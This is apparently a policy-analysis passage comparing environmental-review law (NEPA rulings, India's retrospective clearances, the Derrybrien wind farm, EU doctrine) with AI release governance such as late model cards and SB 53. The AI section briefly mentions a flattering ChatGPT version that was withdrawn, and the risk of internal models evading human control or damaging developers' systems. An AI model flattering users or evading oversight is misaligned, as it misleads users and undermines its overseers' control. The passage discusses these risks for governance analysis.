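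Two of the three judges held that the EA came too late. An agency must finish its NEPA documents before it makes an "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", and in their view NOAA had made one in March 1996. If the EA had then predicted serious harm, NOAA might have had to break its contract. It could have avoided this problem by making the contract conditional on the result of the review. The judges thought it highly likely that the contract had slanted the EA. But they accepted that an agency may have a preferred option, and may even support a proposal, before finishing its environmental review.

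Judge Kleinfeld dissented because the majority had not found anything wrong with the EA itself. He argued that agencies write these studies about things they want to do, and that punishing them for showing a preference would only teach them to keep it out of the written record. He also denied that the contract was irreversible. Nobody could harpoon a whale until the Commission had agreed and NOAA had issued regulations, and the second contract did not oblige NOAA to issue any.

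He was right that signing the contract killed no whales, but the majority was more concerned with whether NOAA could still say no. NOAA warned in the EA that any sign of the government withdrawing its support would "likely plunge the Tribe into a difficult controversy". Expecting that outcome put the agency under strong pressure not to change its mind.

The judges suspended the agreement and ordered a new EA, which the government would have to prove was objective. They had considered requiring an EIS because they feared that officials would reach the same verdict again. NOAA's new EA found no significant impact, and in *Anderson v. Evans* (2004) the Ninth Circuit required an EIS after all. NOAA finished it in 2023 and authorized a limited hunt in 2024. Makah hunters had killed one whale under the first approval, in May 1999. The tribe then waited 25 years for the next approval, largely because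 NOAA had made the agreement before assessing its impact.

*Metcalf* is still precedent in the western states, but a weaker one. It relied partly on the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations, which the Council withdrew in 2025. Those regulations also separately barred steps that would limit the choice of alternatives before the agency decided. NEPA itself still requires an EIS to accompany a proposal through the agency's review, which would be pointless if the agency had already decided. *Seven County* creates a bigger difficulty, because under it a court need not overturn an approval unless a better study might have changed the agency's decision. The *Metcalf* majority overturned an approval without identifying a mistake in the study. A challenger today would probably have to show what the early commitment had kept out of the EA.

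### India's three rulings

India has required environmental clearance for specified projects since 1994, and a 2006 notification expressly requires it before construction. Many developers built without it. In March 2017 the environment ministry gave projects already in breach six months to apply, and its lawyer assured a court that this was a one-time measure. In July 2021 the ministry issued an office memorandum, an internal instruction that needs no public consultation, which let violators apply with no deadline. Mongabay-India's *Supreme Court rolls back order banning post-facto environmental clearance* (2025) cites a media report that the ministry has granted retrospective clearance to more than 100 projects and begun the process for at least 150 more, including coal and iron mines.

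The memorandum set a penalty of 1 percent of the project's cost plus 0.25 percent of its turnover during the violation, and halved it for developers who reported themselves. If a factory cost 1 billion rupees and sold goods worth 400 million a year for two years before its owner applied, the penalty would be 12 million rupees (10 million for the cost and 2 million for the turnover), or 6 million if the owner reported the violation. If a tenth of the sales were profit, the factory would have earned 80 million over those two years. The owner must also pay to repair environmental damage, but can calculate the penalty in advance and treat it as a business expense.

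Vanashakti, an environmental group, challenged the 2021 memorandum, and the Supreme Court heard its case together with petitions against the 2017 scheme. On May 16, 2025, Justices Oka and Bhuyan struck down both schemes. They noted that the violators were companies, property developers and public bodies that had knowingly broken the law. They barred the government from allowing retrospective clearance "in any form or manner" (quoted in Verdictum's *Notifications permitting ex post facto environmental clearances struck down*). Clearances already granted remained valid, but developers without clearance faced demolition.

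An association of property developers asked for a review, and on November 18 the Court recalled its ruling by two votes to one. Chief Justice Gavai found that the first judges had overlooked decisions in which the Court had let violators continue on strict terms. Under the ban, public projects worth nearly 200 billion rupees (about $2.2 billion) faced demolition, including a 962-bed hospital, an airport and plants for treating polluted water. Verdictum's *Demolition Of Completed Projects Results In Throwing Valuable Public Resources In Dustbin* quotes his argument that demolishing them would create "even more pollution", because their owners could lawfully apply for clearance and build them again.

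This argument is persuasive for a water treatment plant but much weaker for a coal mine, because most of a new mine's pollution is still to come and closing the mine would prevent it. It also assumes that officials would have approved the same projects on the same sites, although an early assessment might have led them to require changes. Law and Other Things' *A Critique of Result-Oriented Reasoning over Formalism in CREDAI v. Vanashakti* accuses the Court of putting economic and sunk costs ahead of procedure.

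Justice Bhuyan, who had joined the first ruling, dissented. He called the argument about demolition "untenable", according to a newspaper report carried by Magzter. In his view, making polluters pay can only compensate for harm, while prior clearance exists to prevent it. He also noted that the ministry had not contested the ban. His strongest argument was that the Court could protect individual projects, such as a hospital, by changing one paragraph of the May order, without giving up the whole rule.

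The recall reopened the case without settling whether the schemes were lawful, because the second judge in the majority had not ruled on that question. On July 29, 2026, three judges, none of whom had taken part in the earlier rulings, decided it unanimously. They held that prior clearance is mandatory and that a violator must normally restore the site, which can mean closure or demolition. They upheld the 2017 scheme because the government had consulted the public before adopting it and had limited it to existing violators and a fixed period. They rejected the 2021 memorandum because an internal instruction cannot override a statutory rule, and because the memorandum offered a permanent alternative to obeying the law.

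SCC Online's *Can an Office Memorandum Create a Perpetual Ex Post Facto Environmental Clearance* sets out the practical results:

- Clearances already granted remain valid unless someone challenges them individually.
- The ministry must finish processing pending applications, and may reconsider those it turned away only because of the earlier court orders.
- It may not accept new applications under either scheme.
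- The government can create another scheme only through a statutory notification.

Any new scheme must also be narrow and temporary, and must serve a public interest that outweighs the violator's interest. The Supreme Court can still allow a late clearance in an exceptional case.

The judges justified exceptions as a way to protect innocent people, such as families who had bought homes or workers who would lose their jobs. But they protected everyone who had already applied, whether or not any such people were involved. Supreme Court Observer's *Vanashakti III restores rule and exception* calls this relief "more generous than the doctrine strictly allows". Developers may reasonably expect another amnesty, since the ministry opened its second scheme only four years after its "one-time" measure. The Court did direct that future schemes include disciplinary consequences for the officials responsible,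 which could make officials less likely to ignore the next violation.

### An Irish wind farm

In 2003, excavation for a wind farm at Derrybrien, in the west of Ireland, set off a peat slide that killed 50,000 fish, according to The Irish Times' *ESB to decommission Derrybrien wind farm's 70 turbines*. Ireland had allowed the project without a proper impact assessment, and in 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this broke European law (C-215/06). ClientEarth's *Court of Justice comes down hard on persistent failures* explains that, under the Court's case law, states may legalize such a project afterwards only in exceptional cases and must not give developers a way around the rules.

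Ireland created a procedure for late assessments, but the wind farm's operator did not use it and the authorities did not start it themselves, although the state controlled the operator. The European Commission sued again, and in a second judgment (C-261/18) the Court of Justice of the European Union fined Ireland €5 million plus €15,000 for every further day of delay (*Ireland is ordered to pay pecuniary penalties*, 2019). The Court held that the duty to assess continues after a plant starts running. The late assessment must cover the plant's effects since its completion as well as future ones, and it may lead officials to change or withdraw the permission. Both judgments still stand, and the American changes do not affect them.

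The operator applied in August 2020. On February 4, 2022, the national planning board refused the application, against its own inspector's advice. It found "permanent residual effects that cannot be fully mitigated", as quoted in the Irish Farmers Journal's *Warnings of a Mexican standoff over Derrybrien wind farm*. The state electricity company, ESB, then closed the wind farm permanently. The daily fines stopped with the board's decision, according to the Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage's *European Commission confirms closing of Derrybrien infringement case*. They had run for 815 days, which brings the total to about €17.2 million.

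This is a rare case of a late assessment that ended in refusal, but it also supports Chief Justice Gavai's argument. RTÉ reported that the board blamed early construction work for some of the unacceptable effects, and stopping the turbines nineteen years later could not undo the fish kill. The closure removed about 1 percent of the island's wind capacity. It may deter other developers, but the state paid the fines, and the operator had sold electricity for about sixteen years. An assessment before construction could have kept the turbines off unstable peat.

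### Money spent before the first test

Engineers can study a dam from drawings, but nobody can fully test an AI model until it has been trained. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. A developer therefore decides whether to release a model after spending most of the money, which favors going ahead, as the factory example shows. Developers can reduce the problem by testing early versions and predicting a model's abilities from smaller ones.

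AI developers can also avoid adding commitments, such as a fixed launch date. OpenAI sent invitations to a launch party for GPT-4o before staff knew the evaluation results. The invitations would not have met the *Metcalf* test, because OpenAI could still have cancelled the party. A contract to supply a customer by a certain date would come closer to meeting it.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing card

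Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called "experimental", on March 25, 2025, and offered it to free users within days. The model beat its main competitors on seven of twelve benchmarks, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*, but Google published no model card (its name for a system card). It had promised the White House in 2023, and an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

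Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google used experimental releases to put out a model in a limited way and get feedback, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. A small trial can find faults that laboratory tests miss, and a long report on a version that will change within weeks may soon be out of date. Google's *Gemini 2.5* describes a trial of that kind later in the spring, in which "trusted testers" got a stronger reasoning mode before its wider release. But an experimental release is hard to call limited when anyone with a free account can use the model.

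The experimental stage also has no fixed end. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* notes that Gemini 2.0 Pro was "released as an experimental model only". If the duty to publish starts at general availability, it never applies to such a model.

Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16. In the introduction, it promised reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon", but it removed that promise from the introduction when it updated the card on May 9. Google published a longer report in June, around the time it released the final version of the model. In that report, it disclosed that the model had reached an early warning threshold for helping with cyberattacks, though not the danger level itself. By then the public had been using versions of the model for almost three months.

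A late report does not prove that the assessment was late. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports two possible explanations from Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, who publicly criticized the delay. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them and decided to withhold the results until the full release. Google's statement about testing before release supports the second explanation. If that explanation is correct, this was less serious than NOAA's mistake, because Google's leaders had the evidence when they decided and only the public lacked it. Outsiders had no way to check, but Google could have settled the question without publishing anything by filing a dated copy of its results with a regulator before the launch.

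In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. They asked it to define deployment as the moment the public gets access and to publish its reports on a set timetable. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

Google had a model card available when it released its next main model, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison. Other companies had also published late. OpenAI released the system card for its deep research tool about three weeks after the tool's launch in February 2025, and xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4 that summer.

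California's SB 53 now requires a developer to publish its report before or at the same time as it releases a new frontier model. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice must finish a full risk assessment before release and send their report to the AI Office by then. The AI Office may allow up to 15 more business days for the report if the company is acting in good faith and immediately supplies an interim version. Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 16 business days after releasing the model.

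The "experimental" label could still create a loophole in California. SB 53 does not count giving others access to a model as a release if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception plainly covers a few trusted testers. A company might argue that it also covers a large public trial, but the argument would be weak if most users were simply using the product.

### Use inside the company

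A developer can use a model in its own work long before the public hears of it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it said its staff had already been using the model for programming, sales and customer support. In July 2025 it announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it did not plan to release anything that capable for many months.

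Internal use has its own dangers. Employees may give a model access to the company's code and to the computers that train its successor, and if the model behaves badly, it could damage both. An employee could also misuse the model if its safeguards are unfinished. Thieves who copied its weights would have it permanently. If the model also speeds up research, the developer may build a stronger one before outsiders see an evaluation of the first.

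Companies have good reasons to use a model internally first. Employees are fewer than customers and easier to monitor, and they notice problems that a test would miss. Some internal use is part of evaluation, much as *Metcalf* allows an agency to do preliminary work on a proposal. But internal use becomes a decision in its own right when hundreds of engineers depend on the model every day, because the company then has a reason to explain away a bad test result.

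A trial can also start before the review that is supposed to authorize it is complete. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing GPT-4 on users in India in late 2022 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it.

Some developers have extended their safety frameworks to internal use. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers important agents that it uses only internally. In September 2025, Google DeepMind expanded its safety reviews to include large-scale internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

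SB 53 requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model evades human control. It must also explain how it reviews those risks when it decides to use a model extensively in its own work. It must send California's emergency services office a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The law does not specify which tests the developer must run before using a model internally, and the public does not see the summaries.

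The EU's Code requires companies to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at points they define during development, but the full assessment is due only before the model goes on the market. The report must describe how the company has already used the model, including to build or test other models, but by then that use may have lasted for months. Lawyers disagree about how far the AI Act covers a model that a company never sells.

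### What a developer can take back

| Step | Can the developer reverse it? | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Mostly; it can switch the model off, but not recover stolen weights | Framework covers the risks; regular summaries to the state | Lighter tests during development |
| Public access online | Yes, though past harm remains | Published report by the day of release | Full assessment before release; report by then, or up to 15 business days later |
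| Published weights | No | Same deadline as for online access | Same deadline as for online access |

When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can withdraw it within hours, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025. This makes a late evaluation less dangerous, because the developer can still end the harm after a bad result. But withdrawal becomes harder as people grow to depend on the model. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and after users protested it restored the old model to paying customers within days. Safety was not the reason OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, but a company that withdrew a popular model for safety reasons would face the same protests. The model's users would be in a similar position to the Indian families who had bought homes in unlawful buildings.

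Publishing a model's weights is an irretrievable commitment, because nobody can withdraw them afterward. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove the files but could not delete the copies people had already made. Irish officials could at least stop the turbines at Derrybrien, but a regulator who found a published model too dangerous could fine the developer and still not be able to switch the model off.

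There is therefore a strong case for requiring a complete, independently checked assessment before a developer publishes a model's weights, even if the rules allow more time for models served online. SB 53 and the Code set the same deadlines for both kinds of release. The Code does require the developer to finish its own assessment before release, but if the AI Office agreed to the 15 extra days, it could receive the full report after thousands of people had downloaded the model.

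## Which safeguards courts have enforced

When lawyers say a safeguard has held up in court, they can mean that judges treat the duty as binding, that judges have found agencies in breach of it, or that the remedy judges ordered changed what happened to the forest or the river. The groups that sued over the four pipeline upgrades in *Delaware Riverkeeper* won in the first two senses, but several of the projects were already finished and the trees along the route were gone. Most of NEPA's duties hold up best in the first sense and worst in the third.

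### How often agencies win

*Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) covers 1,499 NEPA lawsuits filed from 2001 to 2013, using records the Council on Environmental Quality once kept. *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors faster permitting, examines later appeals. The institute's 2025 follow-up, *The Procedural Hangover*, adds trial courts. Danko and colleagues counted the appeals rulings from 2025.

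| Count | Cases | How agencies did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | 1,499 suits, 2001–2013 | Won 63%, lost 19%, settled or other 18% | Median of 23 months, taken from another study |
| Breakthrough Institute, first study | 387 appeals, 2013–2022 | Won about 80% | Average of 4.2 years from the published study to the end of the appeal |
| Breakthrough Institute, second study | More than 1,400 cases in trial and appeals courts | Judges found a flaw and ordered a remedy in 26% of rulings | Median of 1 year 7 months in court; more than 6 years for 7% of projects |
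| Danko and colleagues | 32 appeals rulings in 2025 | Won 71% overall, and 92% after *Seven County* | Not measured |

Agencies win most cases by every count. *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta* (Lazarus 2025) reports that environmental plaintiffs have lost all eighteen NEPA cases in the Supreme Court since 1970. However, the percentages in the table do not measure quite the same thing. Ruple and Race count a case as a government win even if the judge dismissed it because the plaintiffs had no right to sue or had sued too early, without ruling on the environmental study.

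In Ruple and Race's data, plaintiffs obtained 226 orders sending a decision back to the agency, 118 permanent injunctions, 234 settlements and 128 temporary orders that held up a project while the case continued. One lawsuit can produce several of these outcomes.

Since *Seven County*, judges have found fault with agencies' reviews less often. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reports that lower courts repeatedly cite the Supreme Court's instruction to defer to agencies and apply it to every part of a review. By mid-March 2026, only three rulings had vacated an agency's action, according to Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews* (2026). The 92 percent in the table comes from thirteen appeals, so one or two more losses would have changed it noticeably.

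### What the counts leave out

Few NEPA decisions reach a judge, and those that do are unusual. The share is much higher among projects that need an EIS. Ruple and Race found that judges ruled on the adequacy of 16.1 percent of final EISs and, from 2005 to 2013, held 6.9 percent of final EISs inadequate. Lawsuits are common for some kinds of project. Resources' *Delays to Wind and Solar Energy Projects* found that a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects it examined with an EIS ended up in court.

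Plaintiffs also choose their cases, so their win rate can stay steady even when protection has fallen a lot. Suppose a group sues only when it expects at least a one-in-four chance of winning. If the Supreme Court makes every case harder to win, the group drops its weakest cases, and its win rate in the rest may hardly change. Agencies also distort the win rate when they settle cases they expect to lose.

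The two sides draw opposite conclusions from similar numbers. The Breakthrough Institute infers from the agencies' high win rate that NEPA suits mainly cause delay. Ruple and Race argue that environmental groups sue selectively. They cite work by two law professors, Adelman and Glicksman, who found that these groups won 35 percent of their cases at trial, compared with 16 percent for other plaintiffs. Adelman and Glicksman also found that judges' party affiliation matters most when NEPA's goals conflict with the president's politics, so a win rate partly reflects who was president and which judges heard the cases.

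The law professor Eric Biber makes the best case for caution in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA's Impact* (2025), arguing that a low success rate does not show that the suits were frivolous, and that the threat of a suit may have improved or worsened many projects that nobody challenged. Judge Karen Henderson of the D.C. Circuit wrote in June 2025 that environmental groups rarely win but that "delay is the coin of the realm", because developers give up or never apply (quoted in Goodwin, Bockis and Dixon, 2025). Biber suggests following every proposed power line, for instance, from application to completion. That would show how many get sued, but it would miss the lines that were never proposed for fear of a suit.

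### Reasons given at the time

*California v. Norton* rests on a principle from the Supreme Court's ruling in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943): judges assess a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. The cuts to NEPA did not change this rule, and *Seven County* still requires a reasonable explanation.

Judge Tanya Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia applied the rule on February 27, 2026, in *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. U.S. Department of the Interior*. The Bureau of Land Management had approved up to 5,000 oil and gas wells in Converse County, Wyoming, in December 2020. It had declined to study a slower pace of drilling, partly because it could control the pace in only about two-thirds of the area. In court, its lawyers added that companies could offset a slower pace there by drilling faster on the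 state and private land in between. This argument is plausible, but the Bureau had not made it in the EIS, so Chutkan refused to consider it.

Other judges have enforced the same duty since *Seven County*. In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit reviewed the approval of Willow, a large oil project in Arctic Alaska. The Bureau of Land Management had used full development of the oil field as its standard for choosing which alternatives to study, then approved a version that departed from that standard. The court held that the Bureau had not adequately explained the departure, but left the approval in force.

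In December a federal judge in Montana canceled a forest project near Yellowstone because the record lacked the specific analysis the law requires, according to the National Law Review's *Montana Decision Reaffirms That Federal Environmental Laws Require Specific, Record Based Analyses* (2026). Mondaq reports that the Forest Service had found the plan protective enough before deciding where the temporary roads would go.

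The rule is weak because an agency can often correct the fault and approve the same project again. In September 2024 Judge Chutkan found that the Bureau had used the wrong figure for how much water the local aquifer releases under pressure, and so underestimated how far the wells would lower the groundwater. The Bureau redid the calculation, found no significant change and reaffirmed its approval in June 2025. It then argued that the case was over, but Chutkan disagreed because the Bureau had corrected one error and left the rest of the study unchanged.

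### A finding on every condition

An agency that relies on an exemption must show that it meets the exemption's conditions. The Ninth Circuit required this for categorical exclusions in *California v. Norton*, and in June 2026 the Colorado judge in *Oregon-California Trails Association v. Hogan* required it for an emergency procedure. *Seven County* does little to weaken this duty, because the Supreme Court told judges to defer on how much an agency studies, while the exemption cases concern whether the agency qualified to skip the study.

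Agencies still win if they make the finding and it is reasonable. In October 2025 the Eleventh Circuit let the Army Corps of Engineers use a categorical exclusion despite the objection that the project was too big to qualify. The Corps' regulation applied to minor projects without significant effects, and the Corps had determined that this was one. How much the safeguard protects therefore depends on the wording of the condition, which the agency has often written itself.

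### Alternatives

NEPA requires an EIS to examine a reasonable range of alternatives that are feasible and meet the purpose of the proposal. Congress added this wording to the statute in 2023, so the duty outlasted the Council's regulations.

For Converse County, the Bureau compared no new drilling, the companies' own plan, and a version with the same number of wells on fewer sites. Besides the problem of state and private land, its reasons for dismissing a slower pace included these:

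- It called slower drilling inconsistent with its policy objectives. Judge Chutkan replied that its own statement of purpose included avoiding environmental harm where possible.
- It claimed that it had no power to limit drilling on existing leases. She held that the leasing statute lets the government control the timing and pace of development.
- It argued that the version with fewer sites already reduced the effects. But drilling under that version would go just as fast, and by the Bureau's own estimate the air pollution would barely change.

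The Bureau had also considered only extreme options for limiting greenhouse gases. It rejected carbon-neutral drilling and a complete ban on releasing or burning off gas as infeasible, which they may well be. Members of the public had proposed more modest steps, such as better leak detection and more efficient burning, but the Bureau never assessed whether a package of these would work.

The Petroleum Association of Wyoming complained that Judge Chutkan had ignored *Seven County* (Madison, 2026, *Huge Wyoming 5,000-Well Oil Project Loses In Court, But Drilling Continues*). She did not cite the decision, although it was nine months old. Most of her reasoning should survive a more deferential reading, because the Bureau had misjudged its own legal powers and contradicted its own documents. Her remedy is more open to challenge. She canceled the approval because the Bureau "could reasonably change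 course" after a better study. In *Seven County*, Justice Kavanaugh had asked whether an agency might refuse the project altogether, and the Bureau might only slow this project while still approving it.

Victories like this are rare. Danko and colleagues found nine appeals rulings on alternatives in 2025, and the agencies won all but the one on Willow. An agency can usually protect itself by defining the project's purpose narrowly, since it need not study options that do not serve that purpose. In January 2025, for example, the D.C. Circuit let FERC reject a wider range of options for a pipeline because they would not deliver gas to the applicant. In October, the Ninth Circuit accepted that the Forest Service could put safety first in a project's purpose even if this left fewer alternatives. Judges will still reject an unreasonably narrow purpose, but the Bureau lost in Wyoming partly because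 its stated purpose was broad.

### Public notice and comment

The duty to consult the public has been weakened the most, mainly by the withdrawal of the Council's regulations rather than by *Seven County*. The statute itself guarantees only an early invitation to comment on an EIS and publication of the finished statement. For anything more, a challenger has to rely on the agency's own procedures, so a win against one agency may not help against another. On June 29, 2026, the Council also withdrew 18 guidance memos dating from 1976 to 2024, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

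Courts were fairly lenient about repeat consultation even before these changes. After a wildfire in 2021, the Forest Service cut a restoration project in Washington State by 69 percent and published the final EA without asking for comments again. The Ninth Circuit accepted this in 2025 because the project had shrunk and its other changes resulted from the reduction.

The same court was stricter that year about a plan to kill predators on public land in Nevada. The EA was inconsistent about which areas the plan covered, with a discrepancy of more than 1.4 million acres. The judges ruled that "leaving the public guessing" defeated NEPA's purpose. Both rulings came before *Seven County*, but the Nevada ruling should still help challengers, since an agency can hardly give a reasonable explanation of its decision without making clear where it applies.

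Comments also preserve objections for later lawsuits. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), the Supreme Court refused to consider alternatives that the challengers had not raised during the comment period. The groups in Wyoming could challenge the missing alternatives because people had asked for them during the review. Without a draft to read, the public may learn that an alternative is missing only after the agency has decided. Judges could fairly excuse someone who had no chance to object earlier, but the agency would still have made its decision without considering the objection.

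### When the facts change

*Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) is the leading case on what an agency must do when it learns something important after finishing its study. The Army Corps of Engineers had completed an EIS and a supplement for Elk Creek Dam in Oregon. Opponents then produced a memo by state fish biologists and a federal soil survey, which suggested that the dam would harm fish and muddy the water downstream more than the Corps had predicted.

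The Supreme Court held that an agency must supplement its study if work remains and new information shows significant effects it has not already considered, but not every time new information appears. The Court ruled unanimously for the Corps because the Corps had asked experts to examine both documents and had reasonably concluded that they changed little. But an earlier injunction had stopped construction when the dam was about a third of its planned height. The Corps never finished the dam, and in 2008 it cut a gap through it to let fish pass.

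*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) limited the duty to update environmental studies. Off-road driving had increased on federal land in Utah, and conservationists wanted the Bureau of Land Management to update the studies behind its land-use plans. The Supreme Court unanimously refused to require this. It reasoned that the federal action was complete once the Bureau had approved a plan, so a new study would have no decision to inform. Under NEPA, an agency may therefore ignore even dramatic new evidence if it has nothing more to decide, though other laws may still require it to act.

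Both decisions remain good law, although *Marsh* relied partly on a regulation that the Council has since withdrawn. Agencies did worst on this safeguard in Ruple and Race's data, winning only 52.2 percent of rulings on supplements. That figure is misleading because 23 of their 32 losses from 2005 to 2013 came in 2006 and 2007. In the other seven years, they won 25 of 34 rulings.

The agency won the first test after *Seven County*. On June 6, 2025, in the case where Judge Henderson complained about delay, the D.C. Circuit let FERC extend the construction deadline for part of the Mountain Valley Pipeline without a supplementary study. The majority did not rely on *Seven County*, but it deferred to FERC on whether the study was necessary. Challengers can still win if an agency ignores new evidence while it has a decision left to make, but they will struggle if the agency has considered the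 evidence and given a plausible reason for dismissing it.

### What a court can order

Courts still normally cancel an unlawful approval (vacatur), at least in the D.C. Circuit. Judges there weigh the seriousness of the error, especially whether the agency could probably justify the same decision, against the disruption that canceling the approval would cause. If the disruption weighs more, they send the study back to the agency and leave the approval in force. *Seven County* limited when courts can overturn approvals, so judges now have another reason to leave them in place.

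Judges were already cautious about canceling agency actions. Danko and colleagues list three appeals rulings on remedies in early 2025, and none canceled the agency's action. In one, the D.C. Circuit reversed its own earlier decision to cancel approvals for gas export terminals in Texas. In another, about tourist flights over national parks near San Francisco, a concurring judge warned that canceling the flawed plan immediately would leave the winners worse off than if they had never sued, because the plan also limited the flights. Bloomberg Law's *Gulf of Mexico Oil Lease Sale Sent Back to Interior for Review* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a Washington judge sent the study for a large oil lease sale in the Gulf back for correction but left the sale in place.

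Vacatur cancels only what the challengers attack. In the Wyoming case, the groups that sued asked Judge Chutkan to cancel the EIS and the general approval, but not the drilling permits that the Bureau had already issued. While the case was pending, the Bureau also approved 255 new permits through two EAs and 20 categorical exclusions. She held that challenging these new permits would take a separate lawsuit. Madison reports that the Bureau still issues permits in the area under an older land-use plan. One of the groups' board members has noticed little difference there. An oil company representative told Madison that drilling now goes ahead more slowly, permit by permit, which is roughly the approach the groups had wanted the Bureau to study. The court's order slowed drilling, but nobody has assessed the wells together.

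An injunction goes further than vacatur because it orders someone to stop. Two Supreme Court decisions, both still in force, have made injunctions harder to get. In *Winter*, the Navy sonar case, the Court required anyone seeking a temporary injunction to show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible, and that fairness and the public interest favor stopping the project.

*Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010) applied similar limits to permanent injunctions. The Agriculture Department had lifted its restrictions on alfalfa that Monsanto had engineered to survive a weedkiller. The department relied on an EA, although organic farmers feared that the modified plants would cross with theirs. A judge vacated the decision, ordered an EIS and banned almost all new planting of the modified alfalfa nationwide. The Supreme Court overturned the ban by seven votes to one. It held that a NEPA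 violation does not automatically justify an injunction, and that judges should not issue one if a milder remedy such as vacatur is enough. The vacatur remained, so the restrictions stayed in force until the department finished its EIS and lifted them again in January 2011.

Permanent injunctions fell at about this time, from 59 in 2006 to 2009 to 10 in 2010 to 2013, according to Ruple and Race. Orders sending decisions back to the agency fell less steeply, from 96 to 41. The timing fits the two rulings but does not prove that they caused the drop, since agencies were also winning more of their cases.

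Some critics want to restrict remedies further. The Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop* (2026) describes a cycle in which an agency studies a project, loses in court, and studies it again while the project waits for years. Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* reported in October that the permitting bill, which the Senate passed in November 2026, would instead send more lawsuits straight to appeals courts, although lawyers doubted that this would always be faster. The critics are right that vacatur can do a lot of harm when the error is small, but if the approval always stays in force, a sponsor loses little from a defective study.

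### The pipeline without an easement

The Dakota Access pipeline shows that a legal win can fall short. It runs 1,172 miles from North Dakota's oil fields to Illinois and passes under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River, half a mile upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation. The Army Corps of Engineers, which controls the land there, granted an easement (the right to cross the land) in February 2017, based on an environmental assessment (EA). Oil began to flow that June.

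Two weeks later Judge James Boasberg ruled that the Corps had not dealt properly with expert criticism of its work or with the effects of a spill on the tribe's hunting and fishing. He left the easement in force while the Corps tried again. In March 2020 he found the second attempt inadequate too and ordered a full EIS. In July he canceled the easement and told the company to shut down the pipeline and empty it within 30 days.

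The D.C. Circuit suspended the shutdown before it took effect. In January 2021 it agreed that the Corps needed an EIS and that the easement was void, but it overturned the order to stop the oil because Judge Boasberg had not made the findings that *Monsanto* requires for an injunction. The tribes asked him again for an injunction, and in May he ruled that they had not shown a likelihood of irreparable harm. The pipeline was now on federal land without permission, and the Corps could have demanded its removal but chose not to. That August the operator raised the pipeline's capacity from 570,000 to 750,000 barrels a day.

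The tribe had won in the first two senses, because the duty was binding and the Corps had broken it, but the oil kept flowing. The Corps published a draft EIS in September 2023, about three and a half years after Judge Boasberg had ordered the study, and in the meantime the people living downstream at Lake Oahe faced the risk of a spill. The Agriculture Department took about as long over its alfalfa statement, but there the vacatur kept the restrictions in place, so the seed company had to wait.

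### The European duty to undo

EU law, by contrast, requires member states to "nullify the unlawful consequences" of a missing environmental assessment. The EU's Court of Justice said so in *Wells* (C-201/02, 2004), a case about an English quarry near Delena Wells's home. The quarry had a permission from 1947 but had long been almost unused. The British authorities let quarrying resume by approving new conditions without an assessment. The court held that this approval amounted to a new consent and so required an assessment. National authorities may have to revoke or suspend the permission while they carry out the assessment. Alternatively, the state may have to compensate the person harmed, if that person agrees.

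This duty binds every public authority with the power to act, not only judges. Someone in Ms. Wells's position does not have to prove that irreparable damage is likely, as the Standing Rock tribe had to. Under the same principle, the Corps would have had to act when the pipeline was running without a valid easement.

A later ruling, *Altrip* (C-72/12, 2013), deals with assessments that exist but are defective. A national court may uphold the permission if the defect made no difference to the decision, but it may not make the challenger prove that the defect mattered. After *Seven County*, an American challenger needs to give the judge some reason to think that a better study would have changed the decision. That is hard when the agency failed to collect the information the challenger needs.

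The European duty has limits. Countries can set reasonable deadlines for suing, and the Court let Belgium keep its reactors running for a time to avoid power cuts. In *Leth* (C-420/11, 2013), it held that a missing assessment does not by itself entitle neighbors to compensation for a fall in their home's value. A government can also ignore the duty for years if it is willing to risk fines, as Ireland did at Derrybrien. These judgments still bind EU member states, which no longer include Britain.

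### The safeguards ranked

This ranking is based mainly on whether a duty still binds agencies after *Seven County*, and then on how readily judges find breaches. The remedy depends more on how much the sponsor has built by the time of the ruling than on which safeguard the agency broke.

| Safeguard, best enforced first | Does it still bind agencies? | Do judges find breaches? | What does a win usually achieve? |
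|---|---|---|---|
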